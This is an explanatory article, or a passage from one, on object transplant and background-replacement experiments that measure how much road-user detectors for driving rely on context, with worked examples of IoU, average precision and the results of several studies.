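# Object transplant experiments and the dependence of road-user detectors on context

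## What does it mean to take a road user out of its usual surroundings?

In an object transplant experiment, researchers cut an object out of one photograph, paste it somewhere else, and check whether a computer vision system still finds it. In driving, the objects that matter are road users: pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicles. The system is a detector, a model that takes an image and returns a labelled box for each object it finds. Detectors learn from photographs that repeatedly show road users in the same few kinds of place, so they can come to rely on the place as well as on the road user. Transplants, and related experiments that replace or remove the surroundings, measure how much a detector relies on the place.

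Suppose a researcher cuts out one pedestrian along the outline and pastes the same pixels into three pictures: on the sidewalk of a city street, in the middle lane of a motorway, and on a plain grey background. A detector that used only the person's pixels would return the same result each time, a box of the same size with the label "person" and the same confidence. If the confidence drops on the motorway, or the box disappears on the grey, the cause must lie outside the outline, because nothing inside it changed. Everything out there counts as context: the type of scene, the ground, the other objects, and also the bits of background that a rectangular box takes in between the legs and beside the head. Context dependence is the change in the detector's output when the context changes and the object's pixels do not. (A hard cut edge or a missing shadow can also change the output, which is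 a separate problem.)

### What a detector returns, and how researchers score it

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) call the procedure "object transplanting" in *The Elephant in the Room*. They describe each detection by the coordinates of a box, a class, and a score, which is the detector's confidence. Detectors produce many boxes with low scores, so researchers choose a threshold and discard the boxes below it. Rosenfeld and colleagues show boxes that score above 0.5, while Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) use a threshold of 0.25 in *ContextShift*, a benchmark for context dependence. A pedestrian whose box scores 0.4 would therefore count as detected only in *ContextShift*.

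The tester then compares each surviving box with the boxes that human annotators drew. Suppose the annotator's box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000. Their intersection over union (IoU) is the ratio of these areas, 0.6. With the common cut-off of 0.5, the box is a hit. If the box were 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would be 2,000 / 6,000, or about 0.33. The detector would then have made two errors, because the box would count as a false alarm and the pedestrian, whom no valid box covers, would count as a miss.

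Suppose a street picture shows five pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes. Three boxes each surround a different pedestrian, and the other two surround a poster and a signpost. Recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, is 3/5. Precision, the share of boxes that are right, also happens to be 3/5.

Most papers combine precision and recall into average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision against recall as the score threshold is lowered. AP is convenient, but it can be a little misleading in transplant experiments. If the two false alarms in the street picture have the highest scores, precision never rises above 0.6 and the curve ends at a recall of 0.6, so AP, with the usual smoothing, is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Moving the same five people to a grey background removes the poster and the signpost, and with them both false alarms, but the detector now finds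 only two of the people. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.4, so AP rises to 0.40 even though the detector has lost a third of the pedestrians it used to find. For this reason, Zlotnikov and colleagues report the change in misses, false alarms and the total number of boxes alongside AP. Many driving studies give only mAP50, which is AP averaged over object classes with the IoU cut-off at 0.5, so readers cannot tell how much of a change comes from missed road users.

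### Kinds of context

The vocabulary for an object's surroundings comes largely from psychology. In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) proposed that five relations tie an object to its setting, and illustrated the violation of each with a fire hydrant. The hydrant violates Support if it floats in the air, Interposition if the building behind it shows through, and Probability if it is in a kitchen. It violates Position if it is on top of a mailbox in a street, because hydrants are common in streets but not on mailboxes. It violates Size if it looks larger than a building. Size here means size relative to the other things in the picture, not the area the object takes up.

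Biederman and colleagues had already transplanted objects by hand. They drew 42 objects on clear acetate, laid them over 17 background drawings, and made slides of 247 scenes. On each trial a student read the name of an object, saw a scene for 150 milliseconds (too short to move the eyes to a second spot), then saw a dot where an object had been and said whether it was the named one. The 96 students missed 45.0% of the objects in violation, against 24.9% of those in normal places, though Hollingworth and Henderson later attributed such effects to response bias. Two results matter for the road. A hydrant in a kitchen was no harder to detect than a hydrant on a mailbox, so being in the right type of scene was not enough to make an object easy to detect. And a normally placed object in the same picture as a violation, which Biederman and colleagues call an innocent bystander, was as easy to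 detect as in a picture without one.

For road users, it is more convenient to divide context into scene type, supporting surface, neighbouring objects, position in the image, and relative size. (Interposition is left out because an ordinary cut-out is opaque.) These usually occur together, so it takes some effort to tell them apart. For a pedestrian in the middle lane of a motorway, only the scene type is unusual, since many pedestrians in city images also stand on asphalt near cars, and the person is the right size. If the same person is moved to a footbridge over a shopping street, the scene type is normal, but the person is much higher in the image than pedestrians usually are. On the roof of a parked van, the surface is unusual too. If a pedestrian photographed from ten metres away is pasted at the far end of the sidewalk without being shrunk, the scene, surface and neighbours are all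 normal, but the person is as tall as a house. A detector could handle some of these changes and fail on others, so "out of context" covers several different conditions.

Oliva and Torralba (2007), in *The role of context in object recognition*, add pose to the list, since a car normally points along the street. They illustrate this with a blurred street picture in which viewers see a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian is the same blob as the car, rotated 90 degrees.

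Context also differs in how far it extends from the object. In *Context in object detection*, a review of more than 265 publications, Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) distinguish local context, the object's immediate neighbourhood, from global context, which can extend over the whole image. The asphalt under a cyclist's wheels is local, and the general look of a motorway is global. Experiments can also vary the amount of context. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed people objects with surroundings that ranged from none to 128 times the object's area.

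### Why driving data ties road users to the street

Camera cars film from the road, and people mostly walk beside it. *Hidden Footprints* (2020), a study of where in a picture a person could walk, looked at the ground around pedestrians' feet in the validation images of Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street photographs. About 21% of the people stood on road, and another 11% on pixels labeled "car", presumably because a car hid their feet. In street scenes from Waymo, the self-driving company, sidewalk was the surface that best predicted a walkable spot. Those scenes contain an average of 3.8 pedestrians each, but carrying over the places where people had stood in other frames of the same recording gave 362 valid locations per image, roughly a hundred times as many. So even ordinary spots for a pedestrian are mostly empty in any one training picture.

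The objects around a road user also follow a pattern. Most of the data in *nuScenes* (2019), recorded in Boston and Singapore, comes from intersections, and an annotated frame contains on average 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles. *Graph-SIM* (2020) adds crossing labels to 719 of the nuScenes pedestrians, chosen for being in front of the camera car and near the drivable area. Even in this group, only 149, or about one in five, cross in front of the car.

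The type of scene affects how many people appear in each image. *BDD100K* (2018) reports 1.2 people per image for its own driving dataset and 7.0 for Cityscapes, and attributes the difference to its non-city scenes, such as highways. Training on such data gives a detector many examples of highways but very few of people on them.

Road users' usual surroundings vary around the world, so whether a place is unusual for a detector depends on its training set. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) describes over 5,000 pedestrians in Indian traffic, whom the camera car met more often in places without signals or crosswalks. In PIE, a dataset from Toronto, crosswalks and traffic signals structure the encounters. A person in the middle of the road with no crosswalk in sight might be an anomaly for a detector trained on PIE but routine for one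 trained on IDD-PeD.

Detectors are likely to pick up these regularities during training. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, point out that road takes up more pixels in Cityscapes than any other class, and that it looks simple and much the same everywhere. They argue that a network will therefore learn "road" before the more complicated look of a car, and will become more likely to detect cars where there is road. Their claim about the order of learning is a hypothesis that they do not test directly.

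In machine learning, the general name for this danger is a shortcut, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes as a model basing its decision on a spurious correlation instead of on the relevant features. The correlation can come from the world or from how the data was collected. Driving data has both kinds, because people do keep off motorways and the people collecting the data chose to record so much at intersections. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines "spurious" as a co-occurrence that is present in development but not in deployment. By that definition, the link between pedestrians and sidewalks is a good cue until the detector encounters someone who has got out of a broken-down car on a motorway.

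An ordinary test set will not expose the problem, because it normally comes from the same cars on the same kinds of street as the training set. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pedestrians, 990 in ordinary places and 10 in odd ones. Detector A uses only the person's pixels and finds 90% of people wherever they are, so it finds 891 of the 990 and 9 of the 10. Detector B also uses the surroundings, which help it with a few blurry figures, so it finds 900 of the 990 but none of the 10. Both detectors have a recall of 0.90, so the overall score does not reveal that B misses everyone in an odd place. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, makes the general point that a model that relies on such a correlation does badly on test sets that do not share it. Telling the two detectors apart therefore requires pictures of people in odd places, and real ones are scarce because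 people are rarely there.

### From adding context to editing it

Early computer vision research on context mostly tried to make more use of it. *Statistical Context Priming for Object Detection* (Torralba and Sinha, 2001) presented a model that predicts the locations and sizes of objects from a coarse analysis of the whole image. *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (Torralba, 2003), which cites the 1982 experiments, developed the idea into a framework that uses statistics of simple image features across the scene to determine which objects to expect, where to look for them and at what scale. The contextual part of such a system is explicit, so an engineer can inspect it or switch it off.

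Deep neural networks changed that. According to *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018), a convolutional network condenses an object and its surroundings together into compact features, making it hard to know which of them a decision rests on. Researchers can still edit the image and compare the network's outputs. There are three main ways to edit it, and they test different things.

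| Experiment | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant into another image | The object's pixels | Scene type, surface and neighbours, usually also position and relative size |
| Transplant within one image | The object's pixels, the scene type, which neighbours are present | Position, surface, distance to the neighbours |
| Background replacement | The objects' pixels and their arrangement | Scene type and surface |
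| Context removal | The target object, its place and most of the scene | One surface or one neighbouring object |

In the transplants of Rosenfeld and colleagues, a program picks two images at random and copies one object from the second into the first, taking only the pixels inside the object's annotated outline. It repeats this at steps of 10 pixels across the picture, which gives about a thousand test images per pair. Since the rest of the host picture stays the same, comparing detections before and after also shows whether the added object disturbed the detection of objects already there. Zlotnikov and colleagues move an object within its own scene and fill the hole with generated background (inpainting). They also rotate and rescale objects, and count all of these as changes in the object's relation to its context. By the stricter definition used here, only the shift in position qualifies,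 because a shrunken pedestrian has lost detail as well as its familiar size.

Background replacement keeps the road users and changes the scene around them. In *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) test whether a detector still finds a car when there is no road. They cut the road users out of driving images and blend them into pictures from BG-20K, a collection of 20,000 backgrounds. In one version, each image gets its own random background, which averages over many surroundings. In another, all the images share one background, so that any difference between, say, buses and bicycles cannot come from the backdrop, and the researchers repeat this test with five backdrops. The weakness of the design is that road users from the same image stay together, so in a row of parked cars moved to a forest, each car may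 still help the detector find the next. Zlotnikov and colleagues avoid this in part of their benchmark by using only images with one labelled object and backgrounds without any detectable objects. They also use plain colours, gradients and soft noise, which remove the old scene without adding a new one.

Context removal is the most precise of the designs. Shetty and colleagues erase one object, inpaint the gap, and measure how the model's output changes for everything else. They erase only objects that fill less than 30% of the image, because inpainting struggles with large holes, which rules out removing a road. Their models classify images or label pixels rather than return boxes, so their IoU scores measure how accurately the model still labels a region, such as the sidewalk, after a car is removed. Son and colleagues (2024) test a detector without the road, either by masking the road's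 pixels or by setting the network's internal values for that region to zero, and count how many detections change.

Shetty and colleagues test the object without its context and also the context without its object, where the error to look for is a hallucination. On a street, the second test would involve erasing the pedestrian, keeping the crosswalk, and checking whether the detector still detects a person.

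## What happens when an object is placed at many positions in one picture?

A detector may miss an object at one position by chance. Moving the cut-out across the whole picture and running the detector at each position is more informative, because the object's pixels stay the same and the rest of the picture changes only where the object covers it. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this in 2018 with an elephant in a picture of a living room. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues scattered computer-generated objects over the road in photographs of streets.

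### An elephant in a living room

The living room photograph comes from COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday scenes, and shows a man on the edge of a chair playing a video game. In the unedited picture, the detector found a person, a couch, a television, a chair and some books. The detector was the most accurate of the five in the study and had been trained on COCO's training images, whose labelled classes include "elephant".

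Rosenfeld and colleagues show the elephant at eleven positions. The detector returned no box for it at five of them and a box labeled "chair" at another. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, a news article about the study, also mentions the label "sheep". Detections of other objects changed too, even far from the elephant. The detector missed the cup at two positions and the books at five, and it once labeled the chair a couch.

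On a road, these would be different accidents. If the elephant were a person walking along a motorway, a vanished or mislabelled box would mean that the car had failed to detect that person. The effect on the cup and the books corresponds to losing an ordinary cyclist because something odd is standing elsewhere in the picture. Quanta Magazine's warning about driving is of the second kind: a car that goes blind to a pedestrian because it passed a turkey by the roadside a second earlier. (The experiment edits single images, so strictly the turkey would have to be in the same frame.)

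Rosenfeld and colleagues admit that the elephant may look contrived, so they also let a program choose the pictures and objects at random. The program discards objects that are too large to move around or so small that only their context would identify them. The printed examples are still not typical. Rosenfeld and colleagues found them by ranking the edited images on how many object classes the detector reported only after the edit, which puts the strangest results first.

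One of these examples is a picture of hot dogs with a keyboard pasted in. The detector found the keyboard with high confidence, but it relabelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut, and the visible part of a small sign as a book. When the keyboard was in a different position, the detector labelled the area under the table as a couch. So a detector can identify the transplanted object correctly and still mislabel other parts of the picture.

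Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects to a new place within the same image, so that every class in the picture was already there. They did this to remove the objection that nobody should expect a network to cope with a combination it has never seen, such as an elephant in a living room. They partly agree with that objection, though they point out that people can cope with such combinations, if more slowly. The copied objects still produced odd detections. The foot of a cow was detected as a "remote" when it was near a television, and the bottom of a plant, partly hidden and close to someone's hand, was detected as a handbag or a cup.

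The new labels seem to fit the neighbouring objects, which suggests that context plays a part. But a half-hidden plant pot also looks a lot like a cup, and the test covers only four pictures, without any counts. Zlotnikov and colleagues later measured the effect of moving an object within its own image and found it the mildest of their harmful geometric changes. Five current detectors kept 94% of their AP on average, compared with 57% when the object was rotated.

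### How often the other objects suffer

For numbers, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels and compared the detections before and after each transplant. They pair each old box with a new box of the same class, choosing the pairs so that the total overlap is as large as possible. The matching score is then

S = (sum of the IoUs of the paired boxes) / max(boxes after − 1, boxes before).

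Subtracting one ensures that finding the pasted object does not lower the score. A score of 1 means that every original detection remains in exactly the same place.

Suppose the detector first finds a person, a television, a cup and a chair. After the transplant, it returns five boxes. It finds the elephant, the person with an IoU of 1.0, the television and the cup with 0.9 each, and a couch where it had found the chair. The couch has no match because the detector found no couch before the transplant. The score is (1.0 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.7. If the comparison ignores class labels and the couch's box overlaps the old chair's with an IoU of 0.8, the score rises to 0.9.

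The study reports the share of positions that count as "affected" at different thresholds.

| Positions where the other detections changed (%) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All positions, ignoring class labels | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
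| Pasted object covers no other object | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the transplant changed the other detections at 20.6% of positions. Much of this happened because the pasted object hid other objects, which would make them harder for any viewer to recognize. Where it covered none of them, the other detections still changed at 4.5% of positions, even though those objects' own pixels were unchanged.

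The strictest column matters less than it appears to. If a box 100 pixels wide moves sideways by one pixel, its overlap with its original position is 99/101, or about 0.98, which is below the 0.99 threshold. A shift this small would hardly affect a driving system.

This table measures harm to the detection of objects that were in the photograph from the start, not how often the detector missed the pasted elephant or keyboard. Those misses are more relevant to someone interested in a pedestrian in a strange place, but Rosenfeld and colleagues show them only in pictures and give no overall figure for how often they happened.

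The threshold also has two definitions. In the text, a position counts as affected if the matching score for the whole image falls below the threshold. In the caption, the threshold is the smallest overlap at which two individual boxes match, and a position counts if any original object has changed. In the example above, the chair has gone but the score is 0.7, so at a threshold of 0.5 the position would be unaffected under the first definition and affected under the second. The 20.6% could therefore be the share of positions where the detections as a whole changed drastically, or the share where at least one detection did. Rosenfeld and colleagues also do not name the detector used for the table. And since positions 5 pixels apart in the same picture give similar images, the evidence is closer to 29 cases than to thousands.

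Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that an elephant could affect the detection of a cup across the room through a chain reaction in non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes boxes overlapping a higher-scoring one. If the elephant hides part of a chair and the chair's box disappears, a weaker box that the chair's box had been suppressing can remain. They prefer another explanation, that the network mixes features from an object's surroundings into its decision about the object, as when a detector mistook a partly visible cat for a zebra. They also acknowledge that the hard edges of the cut-out may be unlike anything in the training images.

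The effect also occurs in systems other than detectors. Google's image analysis service read a sign as "dog bi" in one version of a picture and "La Cop" in another, where the keyboard was in a different place. The keyboard was far from the sign in both versions.

### Does the object have to be out of place?

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, automatically test whether inserting an object changes how a detector handles the other objects in a picture. Their program inserts an object where it overlaps nothing, ignores whatever the detector returns for it, and checks that all the other detections match those from the unedited picture. This comparison requires no manual labeling.

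Unlike Rosenfeld and colleagues, they tried to make the insertions look natural. If a picture contains birds, the program looks for a bird with similar pixels and scales it to the average size of the birds already there. Even so, detections of other objects changed in 38,345 of 292,206 edited images, or 13.1%. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 15.6% across eight systems, four of them commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. In one example from a driving dataset, the detector stopped detecting a cyclist and several cars after the program added another vehicle. An extra vehicle is ordinary in traffic, so an inserted object does not have to be implausible to disrupt the detection of others.

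The 13.1% is not comparable to the 4.5% of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the program is designed to place objects where they are more likely to cause errors. In a trial with a bird and 50 pictures, Wang and Su counted 2,529 errors when they placed the bird close to an existing object and 1,454 when they placed it at random, so they used close placement from then on. When an insertion caused an error, the program also tested more positions nearer the middle of the group of objects. An "error" can be a new false alarm as well as a lost object, so the share of pictures with a lost cyclist or car must be lower.

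Some of the flicker from one position to the next may be unrelated to context. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed whole COCO images on a slightly larger black canvas and moved them by at most one pixel, so every object kept all of its surroundings. One animal's predicted label still switched between "elephant" and "cow". For each image, they then picked the shifts that gave the best and worst results. AP at an IoU cut-off of 0.5 differed between these two selections by 5.1 points for the most stable of three detectors and by 8.1 for the least stable.

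These gaps are between best and worst cases, so a random one-pixel shift would have a much smaller effect on average. But a transplant experiment that shows the most dramatic positions is also selecting worst cases. If a detector finds an elephant at one position and misses it 10 pixels away, the surroundings have barely changed, so sensitivity to small shifts explains the miss at least as well as the furniture does. A change that persists over a whole region of the picture is better evidence that context matters, and researchers need to score the pasted object itself at many positions to find one.

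Detectors have improved a great deal since 2018, but they still depend on context. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) found gaps of 5 to 11 percentage points in current models between objects shown with typical and atypical neighboring objects.

### Recall maps of a road

Mütze and colleagues scored the inserted object in street pictures. They tested mainly open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever a written prompt describes. The best known of these is Grounding DINO. Most of the pictures came from LostAndFound, a dataset of road scenes with small unexpected objects such as toys on the asphalt.

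They first kept the position fixed. They took 179 images from LostAndFound, each with one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels, and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint something new in that object's place. Each prompt combined up to four random dictionary words with the word "hybrid", which produced a wide range of things that do not exist. They then removed the failed attempts by hand, leaving 3,539 images.

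With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 25 of the 179 real objects (14%) and 582 of the generated ones (16%). With "something on the street", it missed 44% of the real objects and 54% of the generated ones. The prompt's wording evidently affected the miss rate more than whether the object was real.

The misses were very unevenly spread. Most scenes had none, while in a few the detector missed almost everything that the generator painted. To check that this was not a quirk of one batch, Mütze and colleagues made four versions of the dataset with different generator settings and up to 20 objects per scene, counted the misses in each scene, and correlated the counts. Between the four synthetic versions the correlations were 0.90 to 0.96. Between each synthetic version and the real objects they were 0.44 to 0.61. (The text describes them as Pearson correlations and the table's caption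 as rank correlations.)

The second set of numbers is more encouraging than it looks, because even a very good synthetic test would fall short of a correlation of 1. Each scene has only one real object, which the detector either finds or misses, while the synthetic count can be anything up to 20, and a yes-or-no result can match such a count only roughly. Misses of generated objects therefore seem to be a fair but imperfect guide to where the detector misses real ones.

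The high correlations between synthetic versions are harder to interpret because, in every version of a scene, the new object fills an oval of the same size in the same place. If the original object was small and far away, all 20 replacements are too, and the detector may miss them for that reason alone.

Mütze and colleagues varied the object's position. They chose some scenes where the detector had missed nearly everything and some where it had missed almost nothing, and made 2,000 copies of each scene. In every copy, the generator painted one random object into a box of 100 by 130 pixels, centred at a random point on the road. Of the 2,000 centre points, 1,600 came from the road's interior and 400 from its edge. They excluded points too close to the image border for the generator's 512-pixel working frame to fit.

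A recall map colours each pixel of the road by the fraction of objects covering it that the detector found. If 40 boxes cover a pixel and the detector found 30 of those objects, recall there is 0.75. A second map shows the number of misses at each pixel. The two maps are best read together, because a pixel near the edge of the sampled area may lie under only two boxes, and two misses are enough to turn it dark red on the recall map.

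For Grounding DINO, the maps show patches of high and low recall on the same road. In one scene where the detector had found nearly everything at the original spot, it had extreme difficulty with objects in the lower right and often missed those in the upper left. Scenes with very low recall at the original spot had areas of high recall some distance away. Mütze and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends on where the object is in the scene, and that no scene is inherently hard.

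When the objects are random, the generator might happen to paint more difficult things in some places. Mütze and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on an image from NuImages, a driving dataset related to nuScenes, and asked the generator for a robot every time. The misses still formed clusters. The researchers call these regions blind spots and report that their locations differ from scene to scene. The locations also depend on the detector and the prompt. YOLO-World, another open-vocabulary model, had trouble in most parts of a road where Grounding DINO failed only in particular areas.

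The evidence for the clusters is visual. Mütze and colleagues show the maps but do not test whether chance could produce similar patches. The method makes patches likely, because a single miss colours a whole block of 100 by 130 pixels. A few isolated red blocks could easily be due to chance, but very low recall across an area that many boxes cover is hard to explain that way.

Some of the misses may also come from the scoring. If the generator paints a robot of 60 by 80 pixels inside an official box of 13,000 pixels, a perfect detection of the robot has an IoU of only 0.37 (4,800 / 13,000) with that box and fails the study's usual cut-off of 0.5. Mütze and colleagues knew of this problem and lowered the cut-off to 0.1 in a separate comparison where the generated objects often came out too small. If the generator tends to paint smaller robots on some parts of the road than on others, that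 alone could produce a blind spot.

### What could cause a blind spot?

Every position in these maps is on the road, so the type of scene and the type of surface never change. Those are the parts of context that would make a pedestrian on a motorway unusual. They cannot explain why detection differs between the left and right halves of a lane, where a robot or a "hybrid" is equally plausible. A blind spot therefore need not be a place where the object is less plausible.

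An object's position in the image could also explain the blind spot. A convolutional network can pick up where in the frame an object is, for instance from the padding around the image, and *Zone Evaluation* (2023) found that ten popular detectors did worse on objects near the borders. But position cannot be the only cause, because the blind spot is not in the same part of the frame in every scene.

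Local appearance is a more plausible explanation for a blind spot that moves. A dark robot in the shadow of a tree has little contrast, and one on cobbles is harder to distinguish from the pattern around it. These surroundings still count as context by the definition used here, since they lie outside the object's pixels, but a detector that misses things in deep shadow has a different problem from one that misses people because they are on a motorway. The generator also paints each object to suit its immediate surroundings, so a robot in shadow may come out darker than one in the sun. The object's pixels are therefore not constant, unlike those of a cut-out elephant.

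Size is also confounded with position. Every box measures 100 by 130 pixels, whether it is just in front of the car or far up the road. Faraway objects should look smaller in a street photograph, so an object that fills the box near the horizon would have to be enormous. The detector could miss it there because its size is impossible.

Mirroring the edited pictures could be a fairly easy way to separate some of these causes. A blind spot caused by shadows or cobbles would move to the other side with them, while one caused by position in the frame would stay where it was. Moving the same robot around the picture, instead of generating a new one each time, would show how much the generator contributes.

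### Pedestrians and cars on the road

Almost none of the objects in these experiments were road users. Rosenfeld and colleagues used objects of any kind from COCO, and their figures show an elephant, a bear and a keyboard. Mütze and colleagues painted dictionary hybrids and robots in their location tests, and their longer list of single objects includes helicopters, hippopotamuses and sofas but no pedestrians, cyclists or cars. Detectors are trained on far more images of people in streets than of robots in streets, so they might well detect a person in a spot where they miss a robot.

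*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test with road users. The researchers inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into 4,273 real driving scenes. They rendered these objects from 3D models of 42 people and seven cars, using the camera's own calibration so that size and perspective are right for the distance. They also added a contact shadow under each object and hid any part that would be behind something in the real scene.

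Each object appears at the four positions that the camera car's front bumper would reach 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds later. The experiment mainly tested whether driving models brake, and they mostly did not brake enough. To check that the inserted objects were recognisable, Theodoridis and colleagues also ran D-FINE-X, a current detector trained on general photographs, including COCO. It found 99.3% of the inserted objects with a score and an IoU of at least 0.5 each.

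Recall dropped a little with distance. About a quarter of the scenes come from a dataset with a wide-angle front camera and more night driving. In those scenes, the detector found 99.0% of standing pedestrians at half a second and 95.7% at two seconds. Most of the remaining misses were objects only partly in view or in poor light.

This is good evidence that a strong detector does not miss a pedestrian merely because the pedestrian was inserted into the lane ahead, but it covers a narrow range of positions. The camera car was travelling at 5 to 40 km/h, so even the farthest position is only about 20 metres away, where a person is large in the image. All the positions are on the path the car then drove, and a person on an urban road is not very unusual, since about a fifth of pedestrians in Cityscapes stand on one. Four positions along one line are also too few for a recall map, and there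 could be blind spots on either side of the line, like those Mütze and colleagues describe.

*ExceptionDrive* (2026) covers a wider range of hazards, which an image editor inserts into real driving scenes at places chosen to create a conflict with the car. It scores the planned path, not the detector's recall. Neither benchmark includes a recall map for road users, which would require placing the same pedestrian, cyclist or car at hundreds of positions per scene, on the sidewalk and the median as well as in the lanes, at the right size for each distance.

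## Are road users still found when the street behind them is replaced?

The robots and rendered pedestrians in the previous experiments always stood on a road. In 2025, Son and colleagues replaced the whole street, including the road, with random pictures from BG-20K. Each road user kept its size, its place in the frame and its neighbours.

### What three detectors lost

Three of the five detectors in the study receive only the image. The first has a ResNet-50 backbone (the part of the network that turns pixels into features) and started from weights trained on COCO. The second, a published detector called ALDI++, has the same backbone but was also trained on unlabeled images of foggy streets to prepare it for fog. The third has a smaller backbone, EfficientNet-B0, which started from weights trained to classify whole photographs. All three were trained on Cityscapes street images, except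 in the Virtual KITTI tests, for which Son and colleagues trained separate versions.

| mAP50 on the original images → on random backgrounds | ResNet-50 | ALDI++ | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 65.4 → 43.1 (−34%) | 70.1 → 50.7 (−28%) | 39.9 → 9.2 (−77%) |
| Cityscapes with synthetic fog | 53.8 → 26.3 (−51%) | 67.6 → 38.4 (−43%) | 18.2 → 3.1 (−83%) |
| Cityscapes with synthetic rain | 56.6 → 26.5 (−53%) | 69.8 → 40.5 (−42%) | 24.3 → 3.5 (−85%) |
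| KITTI | 44.7 → 31.3 (−30%) | 48.0 → 31.7 (−34%) | 24.8 → 10.7 (−57%) |
| Virtual KITTI | 82.1 → 67.1 (−18%) | 82.8 → 67.5 (−19%) | 47.9 → 16.2 (−66%) |

The percentages are relative losses. The ResNet-50 detector, for example, lost 22.3 of its 65.4 points on Cityscapes, or 34%. Son and colleagues repeated the test five times with new random backgrounds, and the Cityscapes scores varied by only about a point, so an unlucky choice of backgrounds does not explain the losses.

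mAP50 gives the few trains in Cityscapes as much weight as the many cars, so a 34% loss does not mean that the detector missed a third of the road users. The study does not report recall, which would show how many people and vehicles it missed. The very poor EfficientNet-B0 result is weak evidence of how a good detector would perform, because that detector was already poor on ordinary streets and had not started from weights trained for object detection.

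Virtual KITTI consists of computer-rendered drives with cars, vans and trucks but no pedestrians. The test images in the Virtual KITTI row are the same ones the detectors were trained on, so the vehicles match those in training pixel for pixel. Two of the detectors still lost almost a fifth of their mAP50 when the background changed, so unfamiliar vehicles cannot explain the drop. Unfamiliar outlines could, because cutting out a car alters its edges and removes its shadow, and the study has no control for either.

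Replacing the background reduced accuracy more in fog. The foggy images show the same Cityscapes scenes, and the cut-out road users keep their fog when pasted onto a clear background. Fog lowered ALDI++'s mAP50 by only 2.5 points on the original streets (70.1 to 67.6), but by 12.3 points on random backgrounds (50.7 to 38.4). For the ResNet-50 detector, the drop due to fog grew from 11.6 points to 16.8.

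Perhaps a detector relies more on the street when the road user is faint, as people do with Oliva and Torralba's blurred car and pedestrian. But the result could also arise because no camera would produce a washed-out pedestrian in front of a sharp landscape. Adding the fog after the transplant, to both the road users and the new background, would distinguish between these explanations.

Son and colleagues conclude that ALDI++ has learned strong associations between road users and their backgrounds. Its performance did fall a lot, but the plain ResNet-50 detector lost a larger share of its performance in all three Cityscapes tests. The table gives no reason to think that ALDI++'s extra training on foggy streets made it unusually dependent on street backgrounds.

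### Some backgrounds are much worse than others

When all the test images share one background, the oddities of that background do not average out. Over five such backgrounds, the ResNet-50 detector averaged 47.6 on Cityscapes, fairly close to its 43.1 with mixed backgrounds, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 1.1 points to 12.7. The range within one standard deviation of the average therefore runs from about 35 to about 60, and the upper end is not far from the 65.4 that the detector scored on real streets.

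Some background pictures did little harm and others did a great deal, though none showed the street the road users came from. We could learn more about the cause by comparing a harmless background with a harmful one than from the average, but Son and colleagues do not describe the five they used. Texture is one possible cause, since Zlotnikov and colleagues found that plain colours did less harm than soft noise on COCO photographs.

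*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a seal detector, tested on 44 seals that were each pasted into 15 environments. The detector missed the seal in 42 of the 660 composites, or 6.4%. It missed hardly any in offices, cities and deserts, where seals don't live, but more in some plausible settings. Beaches had the highest miss rate, at 31.8%, followed by rocky and winter scenes, and these three settings account for 29 of the 42 misses. Sand, rocks and snow sometimes obscured the animals' features.

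The same could hold for a pedestrian in grey clothes in front of a grey wall. An average over random backgrounds mixes this kind of failure with failures caused by an unusual location. The second kind matters for someone walking on a motorway, who may stand out clearly from the background.

### Mask pooling

The other two detectors in the study are the ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 detectors modified to use what Son and colleagues call mask pooling. An ordinary ResNet-50 shrinks its map of the image at an early stage by keeping the largest value in each 3 × 3 patch, whether that value comes from a car or from the road beside it. Mask pooling instead uses a mask of all the road users to determine whether each patch is mostly road user or background, and averages only the values from the majority side.

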